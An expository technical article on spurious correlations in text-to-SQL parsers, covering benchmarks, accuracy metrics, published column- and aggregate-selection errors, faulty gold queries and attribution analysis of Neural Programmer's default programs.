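# Spurious correlations in text-to-SQL models: why parsers ignore the question and select the wrong columns

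## How text-to-SQL models work and what a spurious correlation is

Text-to-SQL models turn questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. A text-to-SQL model, or parser, takes a question and the database's schema and outputs a query that the database can run. The schema lists the tables and columns, with their types and links. A column, or field, is a named slot that every row of a table fills. Text-to-SQL lets people who do not know SQL query their data, but these people are also unlikely to notice when a query is wrong. A wrong query can run without an error message and return a column the user didn't ask for, or a count where the user wanted a stored number. Some of these mistakes suggest that the parser relies more on regularities in its training data than on the question. Researchers call such regularities spurious correlations.

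### The task on one small table

Take a database with a single table, singer(id, name, country, age, songs_sold), and four rows of invented values:

| id | name | country | age | songs_sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adele | UK | 38 | 900 |
| 2 | Sam Smith | UK | 34 | 500 |
| 3 | Rosalía | Spain | 33 | 400 |
| 4 | Stromae | Belgium | 41 | 300 |

A user asks, "What is the average age of singers from the UK?" The correct query is

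```sql
SELECT AVG(age) FROM singer WHERE country = 'UK'
```

and it returns 36. The SELECT clause, here AVG(age), fixes what comes back. AVG is an aggregate, a function that reduces many rows to one value; COUNT and MAX are others. The WHERE clause only decides which rows go in. To write any of this, a parser has to settle which tables and columns the words of the question refer to, a step that goes by the name of schema linking. "Age" is easy, since a column has the same name. "From the UK" is harder: it refers to the country column, and the word "country" never appears.

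*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) expresses the text-to-SQL task as Y = f(Q, D, K | θ). Y is the SQL query, Q the question, D the database's tables and columns, K any outside knowledge the question depends on, and θ the model's parameters. Q and D are separate inputs, and the formula doesn't guarantee that f uses both.

### What parsers learn from

Weakly supervised models are trained on questions and answers, with no queries, so they must find a program (a sequence of table operations such as filtering, counting or selecting) that produces the recorded answer. *Learning to Generate Structured Queries from Natural Language with Indirect Supervision* (2018) applied this approach to SQL, using reinforcement learning. The weakness is that a wrong query can return the right answer. In the singer table, the answer to "How many singers are from the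 UK?" is 2. A query that looks up Sam Smith's id also returns 2, so it earns the same reward as one that counts the UK singers.

Encoder-decoder parsers learn from question-query pairs. The encoder turns the question and the schema into vectors, and the decoder produces the query from them. In *Seq2SQL* (Zhong, Xiong and Socher, 2017), one component chooses an aggregate or none, another picks the SELECT column by matching column names against the question, and a third generates the WHERE conditions. Later parsers often use a pre-trained language model such as BERT to encode the question and schema together (Deng, Chen and Zhang, 2022, *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL*).

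Most current systems use large language models. *Natural Language to SQL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompting, where the model receives instructions along with the question and schema, from fine-tuning, where further training on question-query pairs adjusts its parameters. A prompted model has no text-to-SQL training set in the ordinary sense, so any spurious regularity it follows has to come from its general training data or from worked examples in the prompt, which makes it harder to trace.

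### Datasets and accuracy measures

WikiSQL, which Zhong and colleagues released with their parser, has 80,654 question-query pairs over about 24,000 Wikipedia tables, with one table per query. They generated queries at random, turned them into questions using templates, and had crowd workers paraphrase the questions.

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct SQL queries, written by students for 200 databases, most of which have several tables. Its main test uses databases that do not appear in the training data.

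BIRD, a dataset by Li and colleagues, has 12,751 question-SQL pairs over 95 larger databases with messy real values. It also supplies outside knowledge for questions that need it. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 54.89% on BIRD, compared with 92.96% for people. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) still uses the dataset to compare models.

Each question comes with a gold query, the one that the annotators recorded as correct. Exact match accuracy is the share of predicted queries whose clauses all match those of the gold query. In Spider's version the order of items within a clause makes no difference, and the comparison leaves out the values in conditions. Execution accuracy is the share of predicted queries that return the same result as the gold query on a test database:

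EX = (1/N) Σ 1(Vₙ, V̂ₙ)

Here Vₙ is the result of the nth gold query, V̂ₙ is the result of the nth predicted query, and the indicator function 1(·) equals one when the two results are identical and zero otherwise.

Both measures misjudge some queries. COUNT(id) and COUNT(name) return the same number on the singer table, yet exact match marks one as wrong if the gold query uses the other. Execution accuracy can mark a wrong query as correct. If a question asks for the average age of singers from Peru, the gold query returns NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value, because the table has no such rows. With the same filter, a query with the wrong column, AVG(songs_sold), or the wrong aggregate, MAX(age), also returns NULL and is marked correct. Yu and colleagues warn of this case, and BIRD's annotators adjusted questions whose gold query returned NULL.

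### Correlations in the data, shortcuts in the model

In text-to-SQL, a spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the gold query in the training data but does not follow from what the question asks. *UNMASK* (2026) applies much the same idea to text classifiers, with a method for finding surface patterns that recur across examples but are not logically necessary for the task.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) gives two conditions for a spurious correlation. Some factor must carry information about both the input and the correct output in the training data, and the link between that factor and the output may not hold elsewhere. The paper's example is a classifier that reads patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see a disease and how they format their notes, so the classifier learns to diagnose from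 formatting and fails at a new hospital.

For a parser, the factor might be the topic of the table. For example, people who write questions about singers may mostly want names. Yu and colleagues noticed something similar in older datasets built on a single database, where most questions don't specify which columns to return. A model can learn the default column for that database from examples, but defaults differ between databases and between people, so Spider's annotators had to write questions that specify what to return.

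A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a regularity, so it works on familiar data and fails when the correlation breaks. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed. A test set from the same source as the training set could not have shown that the network was relying on position, because position and shape give the same answer on every picture in it.

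Spider's results show how much the choice of test set can affect a parser's score. When Yu and colleagues split the questions at random, so that training and test questions shared databases, a parser called TypeSQL matched 33.0% of the gold queries. On unseen databases it matched 8.2%, and its F1 score for the SELECT clause, which penalises both missing and extra items, fell from 77.3 to 36.4. Unfamiliar schemas are harder for any parser, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to shortcuts.

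### When a parser ignores the question

A parser ignores the question altogether when

p(query | question, schema) = p(query | schema)

for every question that a user could put to that schema, where p is the probability that the parser gives to a query. Such a parser has the same distribution over queries for "Who is the oldest singer?" as for "How many singers are Spanish?" Running it with an empty question, the partial-input test of a later section, is one way to see how near a real parser comes to this. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a theoretical study of how neural networks learn features, has the term "excessive invariance" for the general fault: the output stays the same when a task-relevant part of the input changes.

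A parser that satisfied the equation in full would be useless, and its users would soon find out. Partial dependence is the usual case. A parser may copy "UK" from the question into the WHERE clause and still select name whatever the user wants to know, so that the equation holds for the SELECT clause and fails for the rest of the query. Or the output may depend on a few words of the question and nothing else:

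p(query | question, schema) = p(query | h(question), schema)

where h(question) records only whether the phrase "how many" occurs. It makes more sense, then, to ask which decision depends on which words than to ask whether the parser uses the question. Feder and colleagues noted that researchers had applied formal independence criteria of this kind only to classification, and a query is a structured output. That is a further reason to treat each choice, of a column or of an aggregate, as a small classification of its own.

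### A constructed example

This example uses made-up numbers and covers only the SELECT clause. Suppose a parser trains on 100 questions about the singer table. Of these, 60 ask for a name, 25 ask for a number of rows and contain "how many", and 15 ask for an age and contain "age" or "old".

A parser that always selects name is right 60 times out of 100 without using the question. Adding the rule that "how many" means COUNT raises the score to 85. The rule seems sensible, and Zhong and colleagues use the same reasoning in one of their own examples, where they explain that the aggregate is COUNT because the question asks "How many". Their explanation is correct for that question.

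Then a user asks, "How many songs has Adele sold?" The table already holds the number, so the gold query is SELECT songs_sold FROM singer WHERE name = 'Adele', which returns 900. The rule produces SELECT COUNT(*) with the same condition. That query is valid and finds the right row, but it returns 1, the number of rows about Adele.

I think the rule that maps "how many" to COUNT is spurious, even though the phrase, unlike a hospital's formatting, is part of the question and bears on its meaning. A question can contain "how many" without requiring COUNT.

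Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar confusion in image classifiers, which label a cat with elephant-like skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of elephants, but the classifier treats it as enough to identify one. A parser that ignored "how many" would do no better, because the phrase is often the best evidence that the user wants a count.

### Why the training loss leaves the rule in place

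Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(gold query | question, schema) over the training questions. For the constructed example, the lowest loss that each strategy can reach (with natural logarithms) is:

| Strategy for the SELECT clause | Correct out of 100 | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the question | 60 | 0.94 |
| COUNT for "how many", otherwise ignore the question | 85 | 0.38 |
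| COUNT for "how many", age for "age" or "old", otherwise name | 100 | 0 |
| Use the whole question | 100 | 0 |

A parser that ignores the question gets the lowest loss by giving name, COUNT and age the probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Once it learns the "how many" rule, the 25 counting questions contribute nothing to the loss. The remaining loss of 0.38 comes from the other 75 questions, and further training reduces it by teaching the parser to tell ages from names. When the parser can do that too, its loss is zero, the same as for a parser that uses the whole question, so minimising the loss doesn't favour either one.

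If we add "How many songs has Adele sold?" to the training set, a parser that cannot tell the two uses of "how many" apart does best by giving COUNT a probability of 25/26, about 96%. It therefore still outputs COUNT and gets 100 of the 101 questions right. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) contrasts this kind of average with the loss on the worst group of examples. Here the worst group is the "how many" questions answered by a stored number, and the parser gets all of them wrong.

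Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, put a size on the effect for yes-or-no decisions. Under their assumptions, a model that fits its training data perfectly takes the log-odds that the relevant content supports and adds a constant for the shortcut value s:

λ(s) = log [ P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0) ]

Let Y = 1 mean that COUNT is correct, and let s be the phrase "how many". All 25 counting questions contain the phrase, as does one of the 76 others, so λ is log 76. The rest of the question would have to put the odds against COUNT at more than 76 to 1 for the parser to drop COUNT. This is only a rough guide because the derivation assumes that the shortcut and the relevant content are independent given the correct answer, and "how many" is partly a shortcut and partly relevant content.

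A flexible network could still lower its loss by learning the exception, but whether it does depends on how training proceeds. *Gradient Starvation* attributes the difficulty to examples that one feature already classifies correctly. These examples contribute little gradient, so little signal remains for learning other features. In the paper's simplest experiment, a two-layer network classified points in a plane. When a slight shift of the points made horizontal position enough to separate the classes, the network used only horizontal position, and neither longer training nor the usual regularisation methods changed this.

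*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a related result for a small network. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third, spurious input matches the label in nearly all training examples. The network learns the spurious input first, which slows its learning of the real rule. If the exceptions are rare enough, accuracy on them tends to zero, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the real rule without the spurious input. Preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that when exceptions make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the spurious input.

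Both results concern networks far simpler than a parser. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) examined language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learned to run needless searches on mathematics problems when a superficial cue appeared in the prompt. The effect was clear when the cue and the task appeared together in 80% or more of the training examples, and it largely vanished at 70% and below. The paper leaves open whether that threshold holds for other cues or other scales of training. By comparison, in the 100 questions about singers, "how many" always appears with COUNT.

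## Irrelevant columns and aggregates in the SELECT clause

A parser that has learned to translate "how many" as COUNT will sometimes return a count when the user wanted a number stored in the table. A parser that misunderstands the table can write the same query, and so can a sound parser given a vague question. The cause is therefore hard to identify from the query, but the error is easy to describe, and most errors in the SELECT clause fall into a few kinds.

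### Kinds of error

The mildest is an extra column. Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested Codex, an OpenAI language model trained on computer code, on Spider. For the question "List names of conductors in descending order of years of work", Codex wrote

```sql
SELECT Name, Year_of_Work FROM conductor ORDER BY Year_of_Work DESC
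```

The gold query returns only Name, while Codex's query also returns a column of years. Both use ORDER BY to sort the rows in the same way, so Codex's user still gets every name in the right order.

A related but wrong column does more damage because it takes the place of the answer. Another Spider question is "Show the name and the release year of the song by the youngest singer." Codex found the youngest singer but returned Name, which holds the singer's name, instead of song_name, along with Song_release_year. A name next to a year looks like a reasonable answer, so the user may never notice the error. *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a cruder case from a question-and-answer site. Asked "Whose post has the highest popularity?", the parser selected MAX(ViewCount), which returns a number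 of views instead of a person.

That query also contains an aggregate nobody asked for. Such aggregates can be harmless: asked which city has the most frequent destination airport, Codex returned the city and added COUNT(*) as a second column. They can also change which rows qualify. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GBV-SQL*, show this with a BIRD question about the charter number of the school where "the average score in Writing is 499". The database already stores each school's average in a column called AvgScrWrite. With the table aliases removed, the gold query is

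```sql
SELECT schools.CharterNum
FROM schools JOIN satscores ON schools.CDSCode = satscores.cds
WHERE satscores.AvgScrWrite = 499
```

and the generated query is

```sql
SELECT schools.CharterNum
FROM satscores JOIN schools ON satscores.cds = schools.CDSCode
WHERE satscores.AvgScrWrite IS NOT NULL
  AND schools.CharterNum IS NOT NULL
GROUP BY schools.CharterNum
HAVING AVG(satscores.AvgScrWrite) = 499
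```

JOIN links the two tables, GROUP BY groups schools by charter number, and HAVING keeps the groups whose average score is 499. The stored score is already an average, so the query averages an average. The SELECT clause is correct. The extra AVG is in the HAVING clause, and it may not be what makes the result wrong. If every charter number belongs to one school, each group's average is just that school's stored score. The two queries would then differ only because the generated one drops schools that have no charter number.

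A missing aggregate is the reverse mistake. *FALCON* (Lee, Rumsey and colleagues, 2026) describes a parser that answers "How many orders were placed last month?" with a list of orders. A parser can also count the wrong thing. For a question about how many molecules have a triple bond, the systems that Shen and colleagues studied used COUNT(*), which counts rows of the bond table, so a molecule with two triple bonds counts twice.

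### How often they occur

The oldest count comes from *RYANSQL* (Choi, Shin and colleagues, 2020), whose parser filled the slots of a query template. With BERT as its encoder, the parser failed on 345 of the 1,034 questions in Spider's development set, which researchers use for testing during development. The later counts come from models that work quite differently, and their categories don't match, so the rows of this table can't be compared as rates.

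| Source | Parser | Errors examined | Errors related to the SELECT clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | RYANSQL with BERT, trained on Spider | 195 classified failures on Spider | 68 in column selection, in any clause |
| Rajkumar and colleagues | Codex, prompted | 100 random failures on Spider, all valid SQL | 8 extra columns, 5 differences in column convention |
| Shen and colleagues | Three systems that prompt GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o | 2,620 errors on BIRD | 383 wrong columns or formats |
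| Lee and colleagues | Qwen 2.5-3B, fine-tuned on synthetic data | 100 random failures on Spider | 10 wrong tables or columns, in any clause |

Column selection was RYANSQL's most common problem, accounting for 34.9% of the classified failures and about 20% of all 345 failures. Choi and colleagues excluded 150 failures from the classification, some because they were hard to assign to one category and others because they were only different ways of writing the gold query. Their one example of a column selection error is in a WHERE clause, where the parser looked for the airport code AKO among airport names.

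A human annotator reviewed the 100 Codex failures and accepted 31 as reasonable translations of the question, including all 13 SELECT errors in the table. These 13 are not a full count of Codex's SELECT errors either, because the song query is among the 69 failures the annotator judged to be real errors, in a mixed category of 51. Rajkumar and colleagues also label 14 failures "shortcuts", but they use the term differently from this report, to mean that Codex relied on world knowledge or table values. For example, Codex looked up Alton airport by its code, ALN, although the question gave only the name.

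Shen and colleagues read 4,602 incorrect queries and found that wrong columns or formats in the SELECT clause make up about 15% of the errors on BIRD and 4% on Spider. This category is broader than irrelevant columns because it also covers ratios with the wrong numerator or denominator. Another 44 errors on BIRD come from missing, wrong or redundant aggregation, and 43 come from counting the wrong thing.

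In their figures, switching the system MAC-SQL from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o reduced its errors on BIRD by 43%, from 786 to 448. Wrong-table errors fell from 87 to 10, but SELECT errors fell only from 115 to 84. BIRD's arithmetic is a simpler explanation than a persistent shortcut for at least some of the remaining SELECT errors. On Spider, where the calculations are easier, the same change of model reduced SELECT errors from 10 to 1.

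FALCON is a method for generating synthetic question-query pairs, and the model in the table was trained on 5,500 of them. Lee and colleagues judged 33 of its 100 failures to be acceptable variations, close to the Codex figure. They count extra columns as acceptable when the question implies them, for instance when a parser is asked for the top scorer and returns both the player and the number of goals. The most common real errors were unneeded WHERE conditions (20), such as a filter for active employees that was not in the question, and results that included too much or too little (18).

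Lee and colleagues blame those two groups on the synthetic training data, in which complex queries are overrepresented. A shortcut would depend on this kind of imbalance, but they only predict, and don't show, that simpler examples would reduce these errors. They suggest that the model chose the 10 wrong tables and columns because it had trouble telling the tables apart in the prompt, which squeezed them all into a condensed schema.

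### Other explanations for the same query

Sometimes a question has more than one right answer. *PRACTIQ* (Dong, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 2,800 conversations about ambiguous and unanswerable questions. One of its categories is the ambiguous SELECT column, where several valid queries differ in the columns they return. Dong and colleagues created these cases by changing the database and leaving the question as it was. In one example, a language model replaced a stadium table's Capacity column with Standing Capacity and Seating Capacity, so "What is the maximum capacity of all stadiums?" had two correct answers. They treat a query that returns both as helpful, but under a benchmark with a single gold query, one of the two columns would count as extra.

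Some questions ask for a column that doesn't exist, such as an Olympic wrestler's nickname when the table has no nicknames. A parser that must output a query can only pick a wrong column for these questions.

A benchmark may also have an unstated convention about which columns to return, as two of the Codex failures show. For "What are all the makers and models?" the gold query returns the Maker column from the list of models, which holds the maker's ID, but Codex joined another table to get the makers' names. For "Which airlines have a flight with source airport AHD?" the gold query joins a table to get the airlines' names, but Codex returned the IDs. The wording of the questions doesn't indicate that makers should be returned as IDs and airlines as names. A parser that gets both right may have learned the annotators' habits, which are spurious correlations. In these cases exact match and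 execution accuracy reward parsers for relying on them.

Codex's extra columns may also be a matter of convention. On GeoQuery, a dataset of questions about American geography, Codex also returned the state's name when asked for the population of the state with the largest area. With ten example pairs from the dataset in the prompt, it returned only the population. Rajkumar and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, so it shows that examples can remove an extra column, but not how often they do. Instructions in the prompt can also discourage extra columns.

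The gold query itself may be wrong. *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks are Broken* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, presented in January 2026) audited the 498 questions of BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and found annotation errors in 52.8%. It also found errors in 66.1% of the 121 questions with public gold queries in Spider 2.0-Snow, a newer benchmark for the Snowflake database system. Both figures include ambiguous questions and mistakes in the outside knowledge supplied with a question, so they are not rates of wrong gold queries. Ambiguity affects 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD examples.

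Some of the annotators' mistakes look just like parser errors. One BIRD question is about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the gold query sorts by Enrollment (K-12), which includes kindergarten. Three other gold queries lack an aggregation that the data require, so a parser that included it would appear to have added an unrequested aggregate.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect on scores by correcting a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and retesting five systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. In 12 cases, correcting the gold query alone turned its failure into a success, and in 11 of those its original query already matched the corrected one. OpenSearch-SQL fell from 71% to 69%. On four questions, both it and the annotators had left DISTINCT, the keyword that removes duplicates, out of a COUNT, so the original benchmark marked the mistake as correct.

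Chen and colleagues reviewed their own system's failures on Spider and attributed most of them to the benchmark. Correcting the annotations raised the system's execution accuracy on the test set from 82.8% to 97.6%. The 97.6% is probably too high, because a review that starts from a system's failures is much more likely to raise its score than to lower it.

Finally, the parser may have too little information about the database. Column names are often a poor guide to what the columns contain, and a parser given only the names has to infer the rest. Rajkumar and colleagues found that Codex reached 59.9% execution accuracy on Spider with table definitions in the prompt, and 67.0% when the prompt also included three sample rows from each table. The average-score query could be a mistake of this sort. Taking an average would make sense if the table held several test results for each school. The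 AVG is unnecessary because there is only one row per school, which the parser can't determine without more information about the table.

### How execution accuracy hides a wrong column

The counts above include only queries that a benchmark marked wrong, so they miss some queries that use the wrong column but are marked correct. Suppose a user asks how many singers are in the singer table, and the parser writes COUNT(country) instead of COUNT(id). COUNT skips missing values in the column it counts. If the table has four singers and each has a country, both queries return 4, and the wrong one counts as correct under execution accuracy. If someone adds a singer whose country is missing, COUNT(country) still returns 4, but COUNT(id) returns 5.

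*SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for databases that expose such differences. The tool translates the gold query and the generated query into logical constraints on a database whose contents are unknown. It adds the constraint that the two results differ and passes everything to a solver. Any solution is a database on which the queries should return different results, and the tool runs both queries on it to confirm this. It starts with tables of at most one row and, in the main experiments, stops at five. A table with one singer who has no country would be enough to distinguish the two counts, because the results would be 0 and 1. If the search finds nothing, the queries can still differ on a larger database.

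The researchers applied this to ten systems on BIRD's development set. The tool found that some queries that had passed the ordinary test differed from the gold queries, which lowered the systems' accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The top system's accuracy fell from 71.32% to 58.80%, which moved it to third place. In one example, the generated query counts male patients with Behcet's disease, while the gold query counts their examinations. The generated query had passed because both return 2 on BIRD's database.

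Parser errors explain only part of the drop. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected 50 of the differences for the system that had ranked first. The gold query was at fault in more than half of them, the generated query was at fault in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%. Based on that sample, the system's own mistakes account for only about three points of its drop. The researchers classified the differences by cause, not by SQL clause, so they give no separate figure for wrong columns.

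There were also 36 questions on which all ten systems had passed the ordinary test but turned out to differ from the gold query. On inspection, the gold query was faulty in 31 of these cases, the question was ambiguous in 3, and the parsers were wrong in 2, so most of these disagreements were not evidence of a shared shortcut.

Execution accuracy is much more likely to catch extra columns. An added column makes every row differ from the gold result, so the query passes only if both results are empty. The metric is therefore strict about an error that annotators often accept and lenient about one that can give the user a wrong answer.

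### When to call it a shortcut error

After checking that the gold query is right and the question is clear, one can call an error a shortcut error if it meets three conditions:

1. The error persists when the relevant words of the question change.
2. Training frequencies predict it.
3. It disappears when someone removes the suspected cue and keeps the meaning of the question.

Let a be the wrong column or aggregate, c the cue, and r the words that should decide the matter. If p is the probability that the parser gives to a, and p̂ is a share of the training examples, the conditions are:

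- p(a | c, r) ≈ p(a | c, r′), where r′ is a changed version of r that calls for something other than a
- p̂(a | c) is well above p̂(a)
- p(a | no c, r) is well below p(a | c, r)

The parser from the constructed example that uses only the "how many" rule meets all the conditions. It outputs COUNT(*) for both "How many songs has Adele sold?" and "How many years old is Adele?", although the correct column changes from songs_sold to age. In its training data, COUNT appears in 25% of all queries and in 100% of those for questions with "how many". When the question is reworded as "What number of songs has Adele sold?", the parser no longer outputs COUNT. It selects name instead, which is also wrong, but the third condition concerns only the error attributed to the cue.

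Each condition by itself is weak evidence. A parser that lacks information about what songs_sold contains may also keep outputting COUNT when the question changes. COUNT is frequent after "how many" in the training data, even if the parser trained on them uses the whole question. And because a cue often carries meaning, removing it can remove information the parser needs.

The frequency condition is the hardest to check in practice. Researchers can check it for RYANSQL or for the model trained on FALCON's data, because their text-to-SQL examples are available to count, but this is rarely possible for a prompted model.

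### The test on two published errors

In the average-score query, the likely source of the error is the word "average", which a parser may have learned to translate as AVG. To test the first condition, one could ask for the school whose AvgScrWrite value is 499, or the school with a recorded writing average of 499. Both versions make it clearer that the number is already in the table. If the parser still outputs AVG, it is probably not using the clearer wording.

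Removing the cue takes more care, because "Avg" is also part of the column name. The experiment needs four versions, with and without "average" in the question and with and without "Avg" in the column name. If AVG disappears only when "average" is removed from the question, the cue is in the question, and if it disappears only when the column is renamed, the cue is in the schema. A further prompt could state that each school has one row. If AVG then disappears, the better explanation is that the parser lacked this information about the table, although the added sentence might also be enough to override a shortcut. Frequencies in the training data can't be checked directly for DeepSeek-V3, the large language model that Chen and colleagues mainly used, because those data are not public.

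The song query is a stronger candidate. The gold query is right, the annotator rejected Codex's version, and the prompt included three rows of the table, so Codex had seen the song names. The likely cue is the word "name", which matches the column Name exactly and song_name only in part. One test is to ask for the name of the singer and the release year of the song. If Codex returned the same two columns as it did for the original question, the words that separate singer from song would have had no effect. Another test is to ask for the song's title and release year. If Codex then selected song_name, "name" would be the likely cause of the original error. Name is plausibly so common in Codex's training code that frequencies predict the mistake, but this has not been measured.

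A single wrong query shows that the parser can fail on a given input, and it can rule out some explanations. Codex picked out the youngest singer and the release year, so it almost certainly didn't ignore the question and use a default query for the table. But it could have produced the song query either because it always matches "name" to the Name column or because it misread this particular sentence. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing other questions.

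## Queries predicted from the table instead of the question

The most direct way to test whether a model uses the question is to remove the question. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) did this to Neural Programmer, a neural network that answers questions about Wikipedia tables. They also deleted words from the questions, added meaningless phrases, and tested the model on altered tables. Neural Programmer builds and runs a short program of table operations rather than writing SQL, but many of its operators have SQL counterparts.

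### How Neural Programmer builds a program

*Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the model using synthetic tables. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions about 2,108 tables. The test tables do not appear in the training data.

Every program has four steps, and at each step the model picks one of 15 operators and one column. One recurrent network turns the question into a vector q, and another turns the choices made so far into a vector hₜ. In the 2015 version, the operator probabilities at step t are

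αₜ = softmax(U tanh(W[q; hₜ]))

Here [q; hₜ] is the two vectors joined end to end, W and U are learned matrices (U has one row per operator), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A similar formula, with vectors for the column names in place of U, gives the column probabilities. The 2016 version also uses individual words of the question and an extra signal for columns with an entry that matches the question.

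The operator formula does not include the table, so the table can affect the operator only through hₜ, which carries information about the columns the model has already picked. With an empty question, the model should therefore predict the same operator for every table at step one, and the table can make a difference only from step two onward.

The operators act on a set of selected rows, which at the start contains the whole table. Take this medal table, with invented numbers:

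| nation | gold | silver | bronze | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Canada | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 7 | 6 | 22 |

A correct program for "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" is `reset, prev, max (gold), print (nation)`. `reset` selects all rows. `prev` moves the selection up by one row, which drops the last row, a row of totals that `max` would otherwise pick. `max` then keeps Norway's row, and `print` returns "Norway". A program with `first` in place of `max` also returns "Norway", because `first` keeps the topmost selected row and the rows happen to run from most gold medals to fewest.

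### Why training on answers can't separate the two programs

Neelakantan and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 questions with their answers, and no gold queries. When the answer is an entry in the table, the model gives the cell in row i and column j the probability

P(i, j) = α(print) · α(j) · r(i)

where α(print) and α(j) are the probabilities of print and of column j at the last step, and r(i) is the degree to which row i is still selected. Training raises this probability for the cell with the answer and lowers it for the others. On the medal table, max and first both set r to 1 for Norway and to 0 for everyone else, so they have the same loss. Only a table with its rows in another order could tell them apart. A parser trained on gold queries gets more help, since the gold query would contain ORDER BY gold DESC and the loss would penalise leaving it out.

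Neelakantan and colleagues noticed programs of this kind in their results. For "who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown?" the model selected the matching row, moved to the next one, applied the `last` operation and printed the name. The answer was right, but the program only works if a single entry matches the name.

### Integrated gradients

Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), to see which words led the model to choose an operator. Taking the gradient of the output at the actual input is simpler, but it can miss influential inputs. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

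Integrated gradients avoids the problem by starting from a baseline x′, an input that is meant to carry no information, and adding up the gradients on the straight line from x′ to the actual input x. If F is the output, for instance the probability of an operator, the score of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α now measures the distance travelled along the line. Take F = x₁·x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The points on the line are (α, α). The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α on the line, so the score of x₁ is

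(1 − 0) × ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2

By symmetry, x₂ also gets 1/2. The scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which here is F(1, 1) − F(0, 0) = 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Although x₁ has a score of 1/2, removing it would reduce the output to zero, not halve it.

A language model represents each word as a vector, and the word's score is the sum of the scores of the vector's components. Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as the baseline, made of the padding vectors that normally fill unused positions, and left the table unchanged. They also set the column priors to zero. These two vectors record matches between the question and the table and help the model pick columns.

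### The gold medal question

One of their examples is "which nation earned the most gold medals". On a real medal table, Neural Programmer chose reset, prev, first, print (nation), and the answer was correct. These are the scores for the choice of first:

| Input | Score for "first" |
|---|---|
| which | −0.21 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| the | −0.09 |
| most | −0.62 |
| gold | 0.98 |
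| medals | −0.23 |
| marker added to the question for a column match | −0.10 |
| table-match prior | 0.00 |
| column-match prior | 1.96 |

"Gold" is the only word with a positive score, and Mudrakarta and colleagues call it a trigger for `first`. "Most", which indicates a maximum, has the most negative score, but not enough to change the outcome. The column-match prior has twice the score of "gold". Since this prior also depends on the question, the trigger may be "gold" together with a column of the same name, more than the word alone.

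The scores add up to 0.99, so by completeness the probability of first was close to 0 with the empty question and close to 1 with the real one. With the empty question, the model chose max on the total column at this step, which is the right operator on the wrong column. The real question made the model replace max with first, so the error comes from responding badly to the question, not from ignoring it.

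The model chose the operator prev both with and without the question, so the operator's attribution scores for the question's words are all zero. These scores therefore can't explain why the model chose it.

Asking about silver medals in the same table would directly test whether the model responds to the word "gold". If the model used first again, it would return the nation with the most gold medals, and the error would meet the first condition for a shortcut, that it persists when the relevant words change.

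### Default programs

Mudrakarta and colleagues then ran the model with an empty question on the tables of the validation set. They call the result a table-specific default program, since only the table can influence it. They found 20 different operator sequences, and the most common were:

| Default operators | Tables | Some of the column names behind them | Kind of table |
|---|---|---|---|
| reset, reset, max, print | 109 | date, position, points, competition | sports |
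| reset, prev, max, print | 68 | rank, total, bronze, gold, silver, nation | medal tallies |
| reset, reset, first, print | 29 | name, year, nationality, rank | player rankings |
| reset, mfe, first, print | 25 | title, role, genre, score | awards |

The operator mfe finds the most frequent entry in a column. The 20 sequences cover 320 tables in total, and the top two account for 55% of them. The column names in the table come from applying integrated gradients, this time to the names.

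The medal default makes sense for a table with a row of totals at the bottom, and Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest that the model learned it from such tables in the training data. But only the column names trigger it, so the model applies it even to tables without a row of totals. Without the last row of the table above, prev would drop Japan, and the model would answer "Canada" to a question about the nation with the fewest gold medals.

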